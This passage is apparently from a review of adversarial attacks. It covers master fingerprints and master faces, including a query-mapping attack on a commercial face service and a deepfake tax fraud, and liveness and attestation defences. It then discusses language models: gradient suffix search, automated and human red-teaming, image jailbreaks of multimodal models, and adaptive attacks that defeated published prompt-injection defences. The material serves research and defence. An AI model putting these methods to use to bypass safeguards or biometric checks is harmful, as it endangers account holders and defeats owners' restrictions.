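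The third step uses CMA-ES, an evolutionary search method that learns which numbers in the code should change together. It needs no gradient, which helps because the number of matches changes in jumps and the commercial matcher's workings are hidden. The researchers ran each search for three days on half of a set of 720 people, then tested the resulting prints on the other half. The middle column below is calculated for an ordinary print with 12 independent chances.

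| False-match rate | Ordinary print | DeepMasterPrint, people not used in the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4% | 76.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.1% |

At a rate of 0.1%, one print would open more than a fifth of the phones if they behaved like the test matcher. The result depends heavily on the matcher. Against Innovatrics, a commercial matcher that the search had not used, a print of this kind matched 3.6% of people at the same setting. Against Bozorth3, an older matcher, a print made from ink-and-paper fingerprints matched 23.1%. Bontrager and colleagues compared only image files, so someone attacking a phone would still have to turn the image into a fake finger that the sensor accepts.

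### Master faces

Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, applied the same idea to faces. They searched the latent codes of the face generator StyleGAN for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \sum_{x \in D} \mathrm{match}\big(G(z),\, x\big)$$

where $D$ contains one photograph per person and $\mathrm{match}$ is 1 if the recogniser accepts the two faces as the same person and 0 otherwise. They added a small network that learns during the search which codes look promising, so that the recogniser has to check fewer bad ones.

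Shmelkin and colleagues tested three face recognisers. They set two to a false-match rate of about 0.1% and the third, Dlib, to its recommended threshold. The best single face from their search matched 17% to 22% of 1,711 people whose photographs the search had not used. They then made nine faces for each recogniser, searching each time only among the people the previous faces had missed. Together, the nine matched 44% to 64% of 5,749 people, but the search had used the same photographs. The faces often looked elderly. The researchers suggest that older white men in the dataset vary less than younger ones, so one face can match more of them.

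*Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reports that ten generated faces together matched about 57% to 58% of 2,500 people who had played no part in making them. Matching new people thus seems manageable, but fooling a new recogniser is harder. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) tested master faces published by two groups against six recognisers from 2019 to 2021. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, the faces matched between 0.01% and 0.31% of people, about as many as a random stranger's photograph would.

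A face recogniser turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and accepts two faces as a match if their templates are close together. Terhörst and colleagues attribute the earlier successes of master faces to templates that fell where those of many people are crowded together. These crowded areas differ from one recogniser to the next. They calculate that if a recogniser separated everyone perfectly, a master face could match at most 12.5% of people when templates have two numbers and 7.5% when they have three. This limit keeps falling as templates get longer, so it would be very low for real recognisers, whose templates have hundreds of numbers.

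This objection is strong when the attacker doesn't know the recogniser. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (2022) had already extended the method to more recent recognisers by searching on them directly, and an attacker may be able to do the same legally. Many companies build their face checks on a commercial service, such as Amazon Rekognition, and often disclose which one. In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik and Hwang (2026) therefore had the attacker buy the same service.

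The service returns only a similarity score for each pair of photographs, but an attacker can use these scores to map the faces. If two faces have a similarity of 0.6, the attacker can place the first template at (1, 0) and the second at (0.6, 0.8). The service's own coordinates differ only by a rotation, which doesn't affect which faces are close together. After mapping many faces, the attacker picks the few points within matching distance of the most people, then uses more paid comparisons to reconstruct a face for each point.

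With 5 to 30 login attempts, this attack succeeded 2.0 to 8.2 times as often as photographs of random strangers would at a false-match rate of 0.01%, and 1.8 to 9.5 times as often at 0.001%. It cost at most $100 in fees. At the 0.01% rate, 30 strangers' photographs would get into about 0.3% of accounts, so even the highest multiple gives a success rate of about 2.5%. The attack is therefore a poor way to target one person, but someone who tried it on 10,000 accounts would get into up to about 245, compared with about 30 using strangers' photographs.

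### Realistic fakes that are not adversarial examples

Known frauds have relied on simpler methods. MITRE's ATLAS knowledge base records a case in China, beginning in 2018, in which two people bought face photographs and identity details on the black market. They used software to turn the photographs into videos with blinking eyes, and fed the videos to a tax office's face check through a virtual camera on modified phones. They then sent fake invoices through the tax system. According to ATLAS, the fraud amounted to $77 million.

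This was an injection attack with synthesised inputs, but the videos were not adversarial examples in the strict sense. A good fake video of a woman looks like her to people, so a recogniser that matches it to her has identified the face correctly. People still recognise someone wearing the glasses, but the model identifies the wearer as somebody else. A master face looks like nobody in particular, yet the model matches it to hundreds of people.

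The attacks are also built differently. The Chinese fraudsters did not need to optimise their videos against the tax office's model, since a good likeness was enough. Wendt classes deepfakes as "misuse" of a benign technology and adversarial examples as "evasion". The boundary is hard to maintain even in that paper, which also counts the theft of almost $250,000 with a cloned voice of a chief executive as an adversarial attack, although the fraud deceived an employee and not a classifier.

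The strict distinction is useful to a defender because making the recogniser more robust could help against adversarial glasses and master faces, but not against a faithful video of the right person. With the video, the system identifies the person correctly but wrongly treats the person as present.

### Checking the person and the camera

A liveness test addresses that error by looking for signs of a living person in front of the camera. Some tests examine the picture for traces of paper, a screen or a mask. Others ask the user to turn their head or follow a moving dot. These tests mainly guard against presentation attacks, and someone who injects video can try to pass them with a face that moves on command. Shmelkin's group suggested animating master faces with deepfake software to do this but left the experiment for later. Liveness tests also don't stop the printed glasses attack, since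 the wearer is alive and present. Asking people to take their glasses off would be more effective against it.

Camera attestation protects against injected video. Secure hardware in the phone signs a statement that the app and the device are unmodified, and the server rejects video that arrives without a valid signature. This is aimed at virtual cameras on altered phones, like those in the Chinese case. The signature doesn't show that the scene is real, so a genuine camera pointed at a high-quality screen would produce a correctly signed fake. A service therefore needs both attestation and a check for fakes shown to the camera. A good score for rejecting printed photographs is no evidence that the service can reject injected video.

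Lowering the false-match rate and limiting attempts are old controls that still work against master prints and faces. Lowering the rate from 0.1% to 0.01% reduced the DeepMasterPrint's success from 22.5% to 1.1%, but it also turned away more genuine users. Limiting attempts gives an attacker fewer chances to get a false match. Paik and Hwang advise companies to be careful about revealing which face service they use, though they note that privacy rules may require disclosure and that attackers can often work it out from published customer lists.

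Services can also look for injection by searching the device for virtual-camera software or the video for signs that no real sensor recorded it. If the detector is a trained model, an attacker can optimise against it too. Sharif's group tried this with a detector for adversarial face images. In its own test, the detector caught every such image and raised no false alarms. They then trained their generator to fool the detector and the recogniser together. In digital tests, the wearers still avoided recognition every time, and impersonation succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases.

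## Does the distinction hold for language models?

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next token. Someone typing to a chatbot controls every character it receives, unlike someone standing in front of a camera. But an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, the way they could make a pixel 1% lighter, and anyone who reads the text can see any edit.

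Gradients are less useful here because tokens can't be changed in small steps. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the gradient shows how small changes to those numbers would affect the loss. Suppose each embedding were a single number, and the only tokens were at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.5, the gradient might show that a slightly higher number would raise the loss. The attacker can't use 0.6 because no token has that value, and the gradient at 0.5 may predict the loss at 0.9 poorly.

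A classifier fails by giving a wrong label, but a chatbot can fail by insulting its user, revealing private data or helping with a crime. Vassilev and colleagues therefore add a fourth attacker goal for generative systems, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. They also distinguish direct attacks, in which the attacker is the user, from indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the model will read for someone else.

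NIST's division between predictive and generative systems depends on what the target does. A language model that sorts reviews into positive and negative is performing a predictive task, so an attacker can still try to change the label it assigns while preserving the review's meaning. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe a text generator by Qiu and colleagues trained to do this, with one loss term for preserving the meaning and another for fooling a substitute classifier. It is close to a text version of AdvGAN. The distinction is harder to apply when the model writes a free-form answer.

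### Searching for text and training a writer

The language-model counterpart of a perturbation attack keeps the request and adds characters to it. The attacker chooses a measurable goal for the model's answer, then uses gradients or another search method to find characters that bring the answer closer to that goal. Vassilev and colleagues note that some additions work on many requests, much like universal perturbations, and that some transfer from models with public parameters to models accessed through a query service.

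The search takes many queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the method behind the attack on Gmail's file-type classifier. It takes 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to find an addition of only 20 tokens. The added text is also typically gibberish.

In the language-model counterpart of a generative attack, a second language model writes the whole input. Vassilev and colleagues call this automated model-based red teaming, where red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. A judge scores the target's answers, and the scores can serve as a reward for training the attacker model. The method needs only query access to the target.

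### Testing one language model with another

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used this approach at DeepMind to find a chatbot's failures before its release. The target was a version of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the test questions. The test has three stages:

1. The writer model generates a large number of questions.
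2. The target answers each one.
3. A classifier flags the answers that it considers offensive.

The researchers first asked the writer for questions without training it to attack. It produced 500,000 different questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%. Sampling questions this way resembles drawing random codes from an image generator that has no information about the target. The researchers then tried showing the writer examples of successful questions, training it on those questions, and training it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well.

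In outline, reinforcement learning looked for a writer $p_r$ that solves

$$\max_{p_r}\ (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log(1-r(x,y))\big] \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_r \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is the target's answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the classifier's probability that the answer is offensive. The reward is about 0.7 when that probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.99. The second term measures how much the writer's choice of words differs from that of its starting version $p_0$. It makes the writer less likely to repeat one successful question. The NAG generator of universal perturbations also had to avoid this kind of repetition.

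With $\alpha = 0.3$, more than 40% of the answers were offensive, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. At 0.4, the questions were about as varied as those paid testers had written for an earlier dataset, and they provoked offensive answers about as often. The two sets of questions exposed partly different failures. The human testers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the untrained writer's questions and at most 19% for the trained writers'. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive answers, 37 did not appear in the human dataset.

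These counts depend on the classifier. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, about 4,900 of the 18,444 failures would be false alarms. Perez and colleagues therefore recommend using a flawed classifier only to find candidate failures, which people or other classifiers then check. A classifier also misses any kind of harm it was not built to detect.

Some other failures were easier to define. The researchers searched the answers for 13 consecutive words copied from the training text and for contact details in a recognisable format.

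| Failure | Test questions | Answers found | What the answers contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied training text | 500,000 | 1,709 | In 821 answers, a passage that occurred only once in the training data |
| Telephone numbers | 100,000 | 3,206 | 479 different numbers from the training data, including about 200 helplines |
| E-mail addresses | 100,000 | 11,683 | 749 different addresses from the training data |
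| Home addresses | 100,000 | 1 | An address that appeared to be made up |

Perez and colleagues also had the two models hold conversations. Offensive answers tended to become more common as a hostile conversation went on, and one offensive answer made later ones more likely. Single-question tests would not detect either pattern.

The developers could use the failures to identify specific repairs. One offensive joke occurred 546 times in the training text, so they could remove it before training another model. Developers also have advantages over outside attackers, including unlimited queries, access to the training data and the chance to test before release. However, they have to prevent every successful attack, because an outside attacker needs only one. The failure rates are for a chatbot from 2022 and are weak evidence about newer models.

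Human testing continued alongside automated testing. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks by human testers on models with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend.

Perez and colleagues suggested training the attacking model and the target model together, as in a GAN. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a system that can do this. It rewards the attacker when the defender gives a harmful answer, and rewards the defender for avoiding such answers. The defender also earns a separate reward on harmless requests, because otherwise it could do well by refusing everything.

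### Attacks through pictures

Some models accept pictures as well as text, which again gives the attacker continuous values to adjust. Projected gradient descent then works much as it does against a classifier, except that the attacker aims for a chosen kind of answer instead of a wrong label. In their survey of diffusion-based attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed report that the strongest attacks designed only to bypass these models' restrictions still search over pixels in this way.

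Generative methods carry over less directly. The survey lists ten papers that involve diffusion and models that read both pictures and text:

- Two steer a diffusion model while it draws. One of them, AdvDiffVLM, tested its pictures on commercial models, including GPT-4V, and was 5 to 10 times faster than earlier transfer attacks.
- One is AnyAttack, which the survey includes although its noise generator is not strictly a diffusion model.
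- Six use diffusion only to draw pictures that another part of the attack has planned.
- One attacks a diffusion model that edits pictures.

Of the six, IDEATOR is the closest to the test by Perez and colleagues, because a second model proposes each attack and a diffusion model generates the image. Its attacks succeeded 94% of the time against the open model MiniGPT-4, 46.31% against GPT-4o and 19.65% against Claude 3.5. Newer models have since replaced all three.

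A pixel budget still limits how visible a change is, but it no longer determines the correct output, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever picture came with it. If the attacker is the user, there may be nobody to hide the change from. The budget matters more when the attacker plants a picture for someone else's model to process, because the owner or the user might notice an obvious alteration.

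### Defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Two of the defences relied on how the developer words or arranges the model's instructions. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

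Nasr and colleagues attacked defences using gradient search, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposed changes, and a competition with over 500 human participants. Against one defence, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases and gradient search in 96%, so both kinds of attack can defeat the same defence. But the researchers consider gradient methods unreliable on text and generally recommend the other three. People in the competition succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had all failed. With images, by contrast, simple algorithms beat defences far more effectively than people could.

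Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could fail, not how much an attack would cost. A defence that makes attacks slow and expensive might still deter some attackers. The rates also come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

A developer can also limit the damage from a successful attack. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) combines a defence against planted text, evaluated by experiment, with a proof that such text cannot authorise an action. In its tests, none of 12 attempts to authorise an action succeeded. Two coordinated attacks on the defence also failed in all 30 scenarios, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. The proof has an advantage over the certificates for image classifiers because it restricts what the system can do and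 needs no measure of how far an input has changed.

### No agreed distance and no single correct answer

Such a measure is hard to find for text. Counting changed words doesn't work well, because adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and preserve the meaning. Alotaibi and Ahmed describe DART, which tries to set a limit by keeping the embedding of each test input within a fixed distance of a reference text's embedding. Within tight limits, DART found more inputs that led to harmful answers than the other methods in its comparison. One other method found more without a limit, but only by moving further from the reference text. The limit keeps a test on a chosen subject, but another model's embeddings would give different distances.

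The definition of an adversarial example also assumes a true label $o(x)$ for every input. A request for a poem has countless acceptable answers, and the same request can produce a different answer each time. The nearest equivalent is the set

$$\{x \mid \Pr_{y \sim p_t(\cdot \mid x)}[\,y \text{ is harmful}\,] > \tau\}$$

where $p_t$ is the target and $\tau$ is a threshold that somebody has to choose. The threshold matters because an attacker can submit the same input repeatedly, as with purification, and even a 1% chance of a harmful answer grows to about 63% over 100 independent attempts. The set has no starting input $x'$ and no budget $\epsilon$, so it resembles the set of unrestricted adversarial examples. The smaller set of perturbation-based examples has no agreed equivalent.

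*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that attacks on language models have become harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on classifiers. It particularly criticises using a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If the judge misses 10% of harmful answers and a defence uses the same model to filter the target's answers, the filter blocks everything the judge would flag. The test then reports no successful attacks, although the missed 10% still reach the user. Companies also change their models without announcing it, which can make a result impossible to reproduce.

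Some failures, such as a copied passage or an unauthorised e-mail, are easy to recognise, and Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear. They argue that it is hard to define what a model must never write, because the same information can take many forms. This is their reply to the view that preventing harmful answers should be easier than classifying images, since a model can withhold certain information in every context. They also think newer models may be harder to attack on average, as others argue, but see little improvement against the strongest attacks.

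For scientific work, they recommend studying narrower problems with precise rules, like the pixel budgets used for images. For example, a limit on how much text an attacker can add to a request would make results easier to compare. But it would exclude attacks that develop over a whole conversation, just as pixel budgets exclude images made from scratch.
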